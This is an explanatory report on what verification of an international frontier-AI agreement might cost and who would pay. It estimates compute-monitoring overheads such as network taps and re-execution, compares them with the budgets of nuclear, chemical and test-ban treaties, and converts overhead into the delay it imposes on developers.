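# How Much Verification Could Cost in an International AI Agreement, and Who Would Pay

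## What a verification budget contains and how it is counted

Verification lets each party to an international agreement check whether the others are complying. Researchers have proposed it for agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because rival states are unlikely to hold back if they cannot tell whether the other side is doing the same. A verification budget would have to cover computing power, equipment and staff. No AI agreement has such a budget yet, so the evidence on cost comes from targets set by researchers, engineering estimates, small experiments and the record of older treaties, some of which are much more reliable than others.

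Suppose that the United States and China agree to tell each other before carrying out any training run (the long computation that produces a model from data) above a certain size. Each state must then let the other check that the computing it declares was what it said it was, and that it did no large-scale computing that it failed to declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate claims. The second makes the job much bigger, because a state cannot show that it ran no secret training by opening up only its training runs. It must also account for its other chips, including those that answer customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms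 the entries, and the data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

### Who checks whom, and with what

The prover is the state or developer that runs the computers being checked, and the verifier is the state or body that checks them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst about both. Its prover is a government working with all its companies to break the rules undetected. Its verifier is another such alliance, trying to steal the prover's code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Much of the proposed equipment is needed only because neither side can trust the other's chips.

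A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a data-centre link. It turns the traffic into hashes, short strings of digits that change if anyone alters the underlying data. The verifier receives the hashes while the prover keeps the data. Each hash serves as a commitment, meaning that the prover can't change the data later without detection. At any later date, the verifier can pick some hashes at random and challenge the prover to produce the data behind them. The prover feeds that data into a trusted cluster, a small, secured set of computers that can check sampled work without leaking the prover's secrets. The cluster then runs the sampled piece of declared work again, a step called re-execution, to see whether it gives the declared result.

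A zero-knowledge proof could replace the secured cluster. It proves cryptographically that a computation ran as stated and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. Cankaya treats such proofs as a backup plan that depends on the technology maturing.

Where to put the taps depends partly on cost. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places them on the uplink that connects a data centre's clusters to the outside world, so the verifier doesn't have to fit a device to every server. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya, also avoids the links between chips, which carry far more data, cost more to tap and tolerate less delay. It suggests keeping the taps very simple and running the complicated checks on a dedicated cluster, which moves part of the cost from equipment to computing.

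### Adding up the bill

Let b stand for the verification budget, the total cost of verification as a share of the cost of the computing it covers. Then

b = h + d + f × k

where

- h is equipment and staff, with the price of equipment spread over its working life;
- d is the slowdown that verification imposes on normal work;
- f is the sampled share, the fraction of the prover's work that the verifier checks;
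- k is the overhead multiple, the compute needed to check one unit of work divided by the compute that did the work.

The product f × k is the compute spent on checks, as a share of the data centre's compute. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and its checking cluster has 1,000 of the same kind, the cluster has 1% of the data centre's compute. In a day, the data centre performs 2.4 million chip-hours of work and the cluster performs 24,000. If k is 10, each chip-hour of original work takes ten chip-hours to check, so the cluster can check 2,400 chip-hours of the original work a day. That makes f 0.1%, and f × k = 0.1% × 10 = 1%.

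For a fixed cluster, the sampled share is inversely proportional to k. At k = 1, the same thousand chips could check 1% of the work. At k = 300, roughly the value *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured for proofs of one small language model, they could check 1/30,000 of it.

Even for plain re-execution, k is likely to be above 1. In Cankaya's plan A, the prover and the verifier each re-run the sample on their own machines, which makes k at least 2. Those machines must also reassemble network traffic into files and screen the contents for forbidden uses, which takes more compute.

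The formula assumes that an hour of computing costs the same in the trusted cluster as in the data centre. A small guarded facility will probably cost more per hour, and that extra cost belongs in h. If f × k already includes the full price of the cluster's chips, adding their purchase to h counts them twice.

The costs of a data centre can illustrate how h works. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the economics of AI, models a typical American data centre with a gigawatt of power for its computers. It costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, or $8.5 billion a year in total when the capital is spread over its life. These figures come from a stylised engineering model, so actual facilities may differ. Epoch spreads the capital with a capital recovery factor, which converts a purchase price into a yearly charge that covers both wear on the equipment and the return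 on the money tied up in it. For servers and network gear the factor is 0.24, so a dollar of equipment costs 24 cents a year.

Suppose that taps, sensors and storage for this data centre cost $100 million, and that guards and technicians cost another $20 million a year. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The yearly charge is then $24 million for the equipment plus $20 million for staff, and h is about 0.5%.

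The slowdown d depends on what the checks require of ordinary work. One well-known problem is that chips round numbers as they calculate, so if the order of operations varies, an honest re-run can differ from the original in its last digits. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reports that common software for running models gave exactly reproducible results without the slower settings, provided that the re-run had the right information and the software avoided certain operations. The experiments also reproduced the output of several Nvidia chips by emulating them in software. These results suggest that d is close to zero for inference, the everyday running of a finished model. They are weaker evidence about training, and emulating one chip on another presumably takes additional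 compute, which would count toward k.

Other measures could make d much larger. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting data flow in and out of a group of chips so that they can answer text queries efficiently but cannot take part in a large distributed training run. This would also hinder legitimate work that needs fast connections.

If we also assume that d is 0.5% and keep the 1% checking cluster, the budget is 0.5% + 0.5% + 1% = 2%, or $170 million a year for a one-gigawatt data centre.

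### The choice of denominator

The same $170 million can look very large or trivial depending on what it is compared with. Someone who thinks of AI regulation as regulation of training runs would naturally compare it with the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI uses the term in this sense, excluding the "derisking runs" that developers do in preparation. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive single run in Epoch's database, whose estimated cost as of July 2026 was still in the hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, with substantial uncertainty.

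Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the filing that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. In the third quarter alone, the company spent nearly $10 billion by Epoch AI's count, against revenue of $16.96 billion, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports.

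| Denominator | Amount | $170 million as a share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, OpenAI, 2024 | about $500 million | 34% | Epoch AI, estimate |
| All research and training compute, OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 3.4% | Epoch AI, estimate |
| One-gigawatt data centre, yearly cost | $8.5 billion | 2% | Epoch AI, model |
| Training, research and internal compute, Anthropic, first half of 2026 doubled | at least $11.9 billion | at most 1.4% | Tom's Hardware, estimate |
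| One-gigawatt data centre, purchase price | $38 billion | 0.4% | Epoch AI, model |
| All compute, Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 times four | nearly $40 billion | 0.4% | Epoch AI |
| Revenue, Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 times four | $67.8 billion | 0.25% | Financial Express |

The rows mix companies and years, and the bill is for a single data centre, so the table illustrates only how much the percentage can vary, which is by a factor of more than a hundred. A regime that covered all of Anthropic's computing would cost more than $170 million. At 2% of the company's third-quarter pace, it would cost about $800 million a year, more than OpenAI spent on all its final runs in 2024.

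The cost of the monitored computing is the most defensible denominator, and it is the one used for b. Taps and registers have to cover the whole data centre, because a secret training run could be hidden anywhere in it. If the denominator were the cost of the final run, people could dispute which run was final, and a developer could change the percentage by relabelling experiments. The cost of verification also largely grows with the amount of computing monitored, while a final run may be a tenth of a developer's research compute or some quite different fraction. Cankaya's suggested ceiling, below 10% and ideally below 1%, is also based on the monitored hardware.

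The other comparisons are still useful. Comparing the cost of verification with a developer's revenue helps show whether the developer can afford it, and comparing it with the cost of the final training run helps predict how legislators will react. But a percentage is of little use to a negotiator unless its denominator is stated.

Even the recommended denominator depends on how long the computers are assumed to last. Epoch AI finds that its model data centre would cost about $13 billion a year if they lasted three years, and $7 billion if they lasted seven. A fixed staff bill of $85 million would be 0.65% of the higher figure and 1.2% of the lower one.

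### One-off and running costs

Yearly verification spending should be divided by the data centre's yearly cost, and one-time spending by its purchase price. If the verifier's equipment costs $380 million once, it adds 1% to the purchase price of the one-gigawatt data centre and, at an annual charge of 24 cents per dollar, about 1.1% to its yearly cost. If the verifier instead spends $380 million every year on inspectors, that equals 4.5% of the yearly cost, but dividing it by the purchase price would still give 1%.

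The one-off costs include taps, sensors, the secured building and the initial inspection. They also include research and development, whose cost no single data centre should bear. For verification built into or around AI hardware, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years, at the optimistic end, to total impossibility. Tens of millions of dollars is negligible beside $38 billion, but the range is too wide to put in a budget as an estimate.

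A much larger one-off cost would arise if existing chips could not support the checks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification through on-chip security features may require replacing insecure chips. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership in Epoch's model, so replacing them early could cost far more than any other term in the formula. This potential cost is the financial reason to favor designs that a verifier can add to existing hardware.

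Running costs include the compute used for checking, its electricity, guards and maintenance. They also include storage, which is easy to overlook. Under Cankaya's design, the prover must keep the data behind its commitments, or remain able to reproduce them exactly, for as long as the verifier may issue a challenge.

### Costs that no compute budget shows

The formula values a slowdown at the cost of the machine time, but a developer may value it at what that time would have earned. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company says demand exceeds its capacity. The figure is an average over research and customer service, so it does not give the value of one lost hour, but it suggests that cost-based accounting understates the cost of the slowdown d.

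A delay can cost more than the checks themselves. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, or a little under $110 million a day. Stopping all of that compute for two days during an investigation would cost more than the $170 million that the example allows for a year of checks on a one-gigawatt site.

False alarms can trigger such an investigation. A re-run may fail to match because the prover cheated, because a stray particle flipped a bit, or because the checking software misjudged an odd case, and Cankaya points out that the mismatch itself doesn't show which. The system is expected to screen millions of workloads a day, so if even one honest workload in a million failed its check, there would be several false alarms every day. Treating each as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, while ignoring them would give a cheater an excuse. The proposed solution is an agreed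 procedure that requires increasing levels of disclosure and ends by attributing each failure to error or malice. The staff for this procedure belong in h, but the budget has no line for the diplomatic damage a wrong answer would cause.

The risk of exposing secrets is even harder to price. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even basic facts about location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information, and Baker and colleagues add that careless verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power. Spending can reduce some of this risk. Duplicate machines, one-way data links and guarded rooms, which all raise h or k, are largely meant to protect the prover's secrets. A very low b may therefore mean that the system is efficient, or that it leaves the prover to bear the risk of theft.

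Having no adequate check also has a cost. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to power off AI chips wherever verification could not give sufficient assurance that nobody was using them for prohibited work. Idling a one-gigawatt data centre would save its owner at most the $0.9 billion a year in running costs. The owner would still bear the other $7.6 billion a year in Epoch's model, nearly all of it the annual charge for capital.

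## What earlier treaties cost to verify and how the bill was divided

The hypothetical bill for one large data centre, $170 million a year, is close to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) annual budget for nuclear safeguards worldwide. The IAEA checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of the agency's operating budget.

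Official budgets like this one are the strongest evidence of what states will pay for verification, but they leave out many costs, which sometimes add up to more than the budget itself.

### Nuclear safeguards

In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Dividing the 2026 budget by the 2024 workload gives at most €57,000 per field activity and €132,000 per site, including head-office work.

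The safeguards budget is also tiny compared with the industry it covers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, puts nuclear energy sales at 0.4% of gross world product. If world output is roughly $110 trillion, those sales come to about $440 billion a year, and the budget is about 0.05% of that.

Plant operators probably bear a larger cost. A full inventory of nuclear material usually requires a shutdown, and Baker assumes that the average facility loses two days of production a year to inspections. That is 0.55% of annual output, worth more than ten times the inspectorate's budget. The estimate is probably too high, because power reactors have to stop for refuelling anyway and inspectors can count the material then. But even half a day would cost the industry more than the agency spends.

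The IAEA's budget also excludes the cost of intelligence. Inspectors looking for secret facilities rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and the IAEA does not pay for those agencies' satellites and spies.

Member states fund the IAEA through compulsory dues called assessed contributions. The agency's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) derives each state's base rate from the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, adjusted for differences in membership. The largest contributor's base rate is 25%, so its share of the €172.4 million safeguards assessment is at least €43 million. The number of reactors in a country doesn't affect its rate.

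Poorer states have long paid less than their base rate for safeguards, a relief known as shielding. Developing countries consistently feared that new safeguards would take money from technical assistance, according to the negotiating history that Baker cites. Of the 180 members, 122 are shielded, 26 pay the base rate and 32 pay extra to make up the balance. But the relief has been shrinking since 2006. States in most of the original categories now pay in full, and those in the last category, which is on a 25-year schedule, pay 88%. A state in that category with a base rate of 0.01% pays about €15,000 instead of about €17,000.

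States have been reluctant to let the total grow. The agency's staff proposed a 2026–2027 budget that would have kept pace with inflation, but members held it at the 2025 figure, €51 million less than proposed over the two years. The agency lists another €159.4 million of operating activities for 2026, across all its programmes, that it can carry out only with voluntary contributions. An opinion column, APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, argues that this risks giving donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. Such influence would be a serious problem for a verifier whose findings rival states are supposed to trust.

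Compulsory dues are not reliable either. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from its diplomatic service (the EEAS), the EU complained that €124.2 million was still outstanding, nearly a third of the total assessment for 2025.

### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which divides the bill by activity. A state that possesses chemical weapons pays to destroy them and to verify their storage and destruction. All members share the cost of inspecting civilian chemical plants for banned production. They divide that cost using the UN scale, adjusted for membership (OPCW, 2025).

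In its budget decision for 2026–2027, the OPCW (2025) set aside €33.2 million of its €82.9 million 2026 budget for verification. It expected only €247,835, or 0.3% of the total budget, from possessor states. The sum is small because the possessors have finished destroying their declared stockpiles, with the United States finishing last, in 2023. A rule that charges possessors therefore raises money while stockpiles are being destroyed, but the common budget must then fund the permanent inspectorate. In the same decision, the OPCW also urged possessors in arrears to pay what they owe and called on 32 states to pay their overdue regular dues.

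The 2026 budget covers 210 industry inspections. Even if the budget's whole verification chapter went to them, each would cost no more than €158,000. That chapter is less than 0.001% of the chemical industry's annual sales, which total several trillion euros. Inspectors can visit only a selection of plants, and fewer when money is short. The previous two-year budget allowed 241 inspections a year. In *Agenda 10(e)*, India objected to the cut and maintained that 241 would still fit within a frozen budget. The members approved 210 for 2026 anyway, with a return to 241 in 2027.

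Under Article IX of the Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member's territory. If the OPCW's Executive Council concludes that the requesting state abused this right, the Council must examine whether that state should pay any of the inspection's cost. The article sets no amount. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so it is hard to say how well this provision deters abuse.

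The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a working verification system even though it has never entered into force. A preparatory commission of 187 signatories runs the system provisionally, according to the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2025). The CTBTO's *The Organization* gives the commission's 2026 budget as $139.31 million, mainly from assessed contributions. Baker counts about 300 sensor stations, so the budget comes to about $460,000 per station per year, including staff and data analysis.

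This sum can't sensibly be converted into a cost per unit of activity, because the network exists to detect explosions that should not happen. It costs about the same in a year with no tests as in a year with several. The cost of searching for undeclared data centres would similarly depend on the territory covered and the sensors used, and hardly at all on how much computing the states declared.

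### Missile inspections

International agencies pool their costs, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union each paid for their own inspectors. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated what five accords then under negotiation or awaiting ratification would cost the United States. It also estimated costs under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, where the office could draw on some experience because the treaty had been in force since 1988.

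| Accord | One-time cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| INF (in force) | 300–520 | 35–75 |
| START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 410–1,830 | 100–390 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe | 105–780 | 25–100 |
| Two nuclear testing treaties | 85–200 | 50–100 |
| US–Soviet chemical weapons agreement | 45–220 | 15–70 |
| Five pending accords together | 645–3,030 | 190–660 |

*Millions of 1990 dollars, United States only. Source: Congressional Budget Office.*

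Prices are about two and a half times their 1990 level, so the five accords together would cost roughly $0.5 billion to $1.7 billion a year today. The ranges are wide because negotiators had not yet settled how many inspections to hold or how much equipment each side would destroy. The figures include the cost of compliance, such as cutting up missiles, and the full economic cost of the work even where existing aircraft and personnel could do it. They exclude satellites. One type of imaging satellite cost around $1.5 billion, according to unofficial figures, although the United States would have wanted most of its satellites even without a treaty.

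START's annual cost would have been 0.2% to 0.8% of the roughly $50 billion a year that the United States then spent on nuclear forces. The office also expected the five accords to eventually cut defence spending by at least $9 billion a year, far more than the cost of verifying them. An AI agreement that let developers keep their data centres running would not produce comparable savings to offset its cost.

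Under the INF Treaty, the United States spent far more on permanent monitoring than on short-notice inspections. Short-notice visits to Soviet bases cost it $1 million to $2 million a year. Monitoring the gates of one Soviet missile plant, at Votkinsk, cost $10 million to $20 million a year, with a team of about 30 inspectors who rotated every three weeks or so. The Americans also installed an X-ray machine there to tell permitted missiles from banned ones, at a cost of roughly $40 million including research. The Soviet Union had the same rights but settled for less assurance. It used no such machine at its post in Utah, and it sent many inspectors on ordinary Aeroflot flights, which saved money but gave away some of the surprise.

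Under the INF Treaty, protecting secrets cost more than looking for violations. The United States reportedly spent around $100 million on communications security near the Utah plant to keep Soviet inspectors from collecting unrelated information, about twice the cost of setting up the American post at Votkinsk. This suggests that negotiators of an AI agreement should expect such protection to be a main item in h, the budget's term for equipment and staff.

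Under most of these treaties, the inspecting state paid its own staff and covered their travel to the point of entry. The host paid for travel inside the country, escorts, meals and lodging. Under the nuclear testing treaties, the inspecting state paid for nearly everything, and the host paid only for building the lodging. Under the treaty on conventional forces, if one state had a base on another's territory, the state with the base would pay for escorts there, and the host country would probably pay for getting the inspectors to the gate.

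Quotas keep an inspecting state from using visits to wear down its rival, since each visit costs the host money and interrupts its work. The INF treaty allowed each side 20 inspections a year at declared sites for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then 10 a year for another five. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until 2026, allowed each side 18 a year, with up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The treaty permitted each country 800 missile launchers and bombers, of which 700 could be deployed at any time (Congressional Budget Office, 2020), so inspectors never came close to visiting everything.

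New START's negotiators streamlined its inspections partly because the military services had complained about costs and disruption under the earlier rules. The chief American negotiator, whom Baker quotes, recalled that these complaints were "loud and clear". A limit on re-execution requests would give a prover similar protection, though it would also limit how much work the verifier could check.

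### Baker's comparison with AI

Baker estimates that direct inspection costs for AI would be lower than those that states accepted for nuclear non-proliferation, or very roughly similar, meaning less than ten times larger. The estimate assumes that the rules cover only compute-intensive AI development in data centres, that consumer chips offer no loophole, and that AI chips contain mechanisms for verification. Inspectors would confirm that the declared chips are present and that nobody has tampered with them. Baker calls the figures back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns against treating them as robust predictions.

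The IAEA conducted 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres in the world, only some of which had advanced AI chips, and notes that the leading chipmakers each reported fewer than 20 modern factories. With the same number of inspections as the IAEA, inspectors could visit each of 1,000 data centres nearly three times a year. At the IAEA's average of €57,000 per field activity, those visits would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards do now, or around half a percent of the annualised compute spending of Anthropic alone in the third quarter of 2026.

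Another comparison counts the objects that inspectors examine. Baker credits the IAEA with 25,000 seals and about 140,000 other items a year. The second number assumes that 80% of 700 facilities have an inventory check and that inspectors examine 250 items in each. For AI, the number of chips to examine in a year is

n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

where N is the number of chips in the world, M the number that a serious violation would need, p the desired chance of detection and F the number of rounds of checks a year. Each randomly chosen chip has a chance M/N of belonging to the violation, so the formula gives the number of draws needed to hit at least one with probability p. Baker sets p at 90% and N at 2.5 billion, a deliberately excessive figure, and takes M to be between 10,000 and 100,000 chips running for a year. The result is 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year.

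There is no official count of AI chips today, so the table assumes 30 million, with 100 million as a high case. It also includes a smaller violation and more frequent checks.

| Chips in the world | Chips in a violation | Rounds a year | Chips examined a year | Compared with the IAEA's 165,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion (Baker) | 10,000 | 1 | 576,000 | 3.5 times |
| 30 million | 10,000 | 1 | 6,900 | 0.04 times |
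| 30 million | 1,000 | 1 | 69,000 | 0.4 times |
| 30 million | 1,000 | 12 | 829,000 | 5 times |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 12 | 2.8 million | 17 times |

Under Baker's definition of a violation, any plausible number of chips today makes the job much easier than the estimate allowed, but this depends more on the definition than on the number of chips. Baker's reference point was PaLM, a 2022 Google language model trained on 6,000 chips for two months. That is equivalent to 1,000 chips for a year, a tenth of Baker's lower figure, and newer chips could do the same work in less time. Yearly checks would also be too slow to catch a two-month run while it was under way. The last two rows of the table apply to a verifier who wants to catch runs of that size in progress, and in the final row the cost is no longer "roughly similar" even by Baker's generous standard.

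The last comparison is of how much inspections interrupt work. Baker supposes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. If a violation takes 10,000 chips, inspectors must examine 0.023% of all chips each year, however many there are, and 0.006% of total computing time is lost. Assuming that AI chips produce the entire world economy, which Baker calls very conservative, this loss is three times the 0.002% of gross world product lost to nuclear inspections. Measured against the monitored activity itself, as b is, nuclear plants lose 0.55% of their output on Baker's figures and data centres lose 0.006% of their computing time, which makes AI inspection almost ninety times less disruptive. With the smaller violation and monthly checks, the data centres' loss rises to 0.76%, above the nuclear figure.

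Baker's conclusion holds up reasonably well for counting chips and checking them for tampering, but it is little help in estimating the cost of finding out what the chips have computed.

### Inspection that uses up computing

An inspector can count fuel rods or check a seal without using up any uranium, apart from an occasional small sample, whereas re-execution uses chip-hours that could have gone to research or been sold to customers. In the budget formula, nuclear safeguards have costs for inspectors and equipment (h) and for interruptions (d), but almost nothing that corresponds to f × k. Baker treats computational costs separately and gives no figure for them, claiming only that research and narrower rules could "theoretically" reduce them enough to keep the overall cost similar to that of non-proliferation.

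This missing cost could easily be the largest. If checks used 1% of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter pace, they would cost nearly $400 million a year, about twice the IAEA's safeguards budget. Checking ten such companies in the same way would cost more in computation alone than the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO together spend on all their work.

An inspector who distrusts the last count of uranium can also repeat it, because the material stays in place for years. A chip-hour is gone once it is used, so a verifier who arrives later depends on commitments and on data the prover has kept.

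The nuclear and chemical budgets also cover industries that change slowly, and even there a budget freeze has reduced the number of inspections. Frontier computing is growing much faster. If the amount of monitored computing doubled while the verification budget and the price of a chip-hour stayed the same, the share sampled would fall by half. Cheaper computing would offset some of this, but a fixed sum in euros or dollars would still be a poor way to fund the sampling.

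Baker thinks governments are likely to be less willing to bear costly verification for AI than they were for nuclear weapons, because AI security has been a relatively low priority for them, but that this could change as the risks become more pressing. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme came close to success while the country was under IAEA inspection, which persuaded states to accept much more intrusive safeguards in the 1990s than they had tolerated before.

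## How much overhead states and developers might accept

No government or developer appears to have said publicly what share of its computing costs it would spend on verification. Researchers who design verification systems have set their own targets, mostly between 1% and 10%. These are guesses about what would be tolerable, and are not based on negotiations or on surveys of the officials or executives who would have to agree to them.

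### The targets researchers have named

Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance of a retrofitted system to depend on keeping its cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. This limit covers only equipment, not guards, electricity or storage. Cankaya's April 2026 research note on network taps sets a limit of 5%, again ideally 1%, for the hardware and deployment of the taps alone. Taps at 4% would meet that limit, but would leave only 6% of the overall 10% for the rest of the system.

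In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang call for "single-digit-percent overhead, not factor-of-two", so that verification remains economically rational at frontier prices. The percentage is a share of the cost of one final training run. They estimate an overhead of $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. The upper end is 10%, slightly above their target, and the estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs.

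In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for verifying training runs, Yonadav Shavit argues that developers would comply far more readily with a 1% overhead than with 20%, and that very strict verification might reduce compliance. Shavit does not specify a maximum acceptable overhead.

A more optimistic figure comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. This is an estimate of the price, not of how much the parties would accept. Plan A would also make developers publish the architectures and training methods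 they use in frontier research, although data centres that serve customers would stay private. Much of the expensive equipment in other designs exists to protect those secrets, so the low figure probably depends on a concession that many developers would find less acceptable than a 10% added cost.

| Proposal | Figure | Cost included | Measured against | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted system | below 10%, ideally 1% | retrofit | monitored hardware | target |
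| Network taps | below 5%, ideally 1% | tap hardware and deployment | monitored compute | target |
| Proofs of training | single-digit percent | developer's extra cost during training | one final training run | target |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | 0.1–1% | verification hardware | cost of a new data centre | estimate |

A system could meet one of these targets and miss another. In Epoch AI's model, equipment worth 10% of a data centre's purchase price adds nearly 11% to the data centre's yearly cost, not counting guards' pay. A checking cluster with 1% of the data centre's chips would use up most of the ideal 1% by itself.

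So it makes sense to read these targets as orders of magnitude. States and developers might accept a system with 11% overhead or reject one with 0.9%.

### What would set a real limit

Bargaining would set the actual limit on overhead, and money might not be the main issue. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept, not seismologists' estimates. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection. Either superpower could easily have afforded four more inspections a year, but inspections also offered opportunities for espionage, which were much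 harder to put a price on.

A state has reason to accept verification if it expects the agreement's benefits to outweigh the expense, delay and exposure of secrets that the checks involve. The most overhead it will accept therefore depends on how much assurance the checks provide. A government might reasonably accept 2% overhead for a system that almost always detects a large secret training run, but refuse 0.2% for one that detects a third of them. It would also consider what its intelligence services could find out without the other side's help.

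Opponents of an agreement can undermine it by demanding more assurance. During the test-ban debates, they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment, and opponents chose the most alarming ones. Daley expects the same dispute over how small an undeclared AI run the verifier must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Each stricter requirement means more sampling or more equipment, so an opponent can keep raising the standard until the verification budget becomes too large.

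Daley adds that this process can reinforce itself. A prover that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves doubt and strengthens demands for more access. Joint testing before negotiations begin could slow this cycle by establishing what a given verification system can detect and what information it leaks. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work for nuclear tests, but AI negotiators would probably have much less time.

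### Overhead as lost time

For a developer in a race, a percentage matters mostly because of the delay it causes. Suppose that the compute a developer can afford grows g-fold a year. If verification adds a share b to the cost of every unit of computing, the same money buys only 1/(1 + b) as much. The developer still reaches any given level of compute, but later, by a delay D for which g^D = 1 + b. Taking logarithms gives

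D = ln(1 + b) / ln(g)

with D in years. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. Growth may well slow, particularly under an agreement, so the table includes lower rates.

| Verification budget (b) | Delay at g = 5 | Delay at g = 3 | Delay at g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 days | 3.3 days | 5.2 days |
| 2% | 4.5 days | 6.6 days | 10 days |
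| 5% | 11 days | 16 days | 26 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 32 days | 50 days |
| 20% | 41 days | 61 days | 96 days |
| 100% | 157 days | 230 days | 365 days |

The delay doesn't accumulate. A developer that pays 10% more for ten years at fivefold growth stays about three weeks behind where it would have been. Most of the targets look mild when expressed as delays, but a doubling of cost does not, because it sets a developer back about five months even at the fastest growth rate in the table.

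The formula assumes that every dollar spent on verification would otherwise have gone to training. But a developer with spare cash could pay for network taps and still buy as many AI chips as before, losing money but no time. A developer that can't get enough chips at any price would lose time, because it can't train on the chips in the checking cluster. The formula also leaves out installation. Shutting a data centre for a week to fit the equipment, if that were necessary, would matter more than years of a 1% overhead.

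Better algorithms can shorten the delay. If algorithmic improvements developed elsewhere tripled what each operation achieved every year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold instead of fivefold, and a 10% overhead budget would cause a delay of about 13 days. But developers also use compute to discover better algorithms. To the extent that they do, the overhead slows that research too, and the longer delays in the table are more accurate.

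Rivals care most about their position relative to each other. If one developer has C₁ chips and its rival has C₂, the leader's advantage in time is ln(C₁/C₂)/ln(g). A 10% overhead budget for both divides both numbers by 1.1, so the ratio and the lead stay the same. If only the leader has the overhead, its lead shrinks by the full delay.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. At fivefold annual growth, a 10% verification budget that only American developers bore would use up about an eighth of that lead, and a doubling of only their costs would use up more than five-sixths. A government might accept either overhead if its rival bore the same one.

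The same rules can burden some countries more than others. A team of guards that costs $85 million a year adds 1% to the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. If a site a tenth of that size needs the same team, the team adds 10%. A country with many small data centres would face proportionally higher costs than one with a few large ones, and so would a country whose chips were harder to check. Developers outside the agreement would pay nothing and would gain on both rivals, though a three-week gain is small for a company that is years behind.

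Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match it. In 80,000 Hours' summary of the argument, Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American developers slows Chinese ones too. If so, the ratio of chips exaggerates what a leader loses by going first. But the argument is about a general slowdown, and it is less convincing for a verification overhead that a Chinese developer could avoid while still copying American results.

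### What developers have tolerated so far

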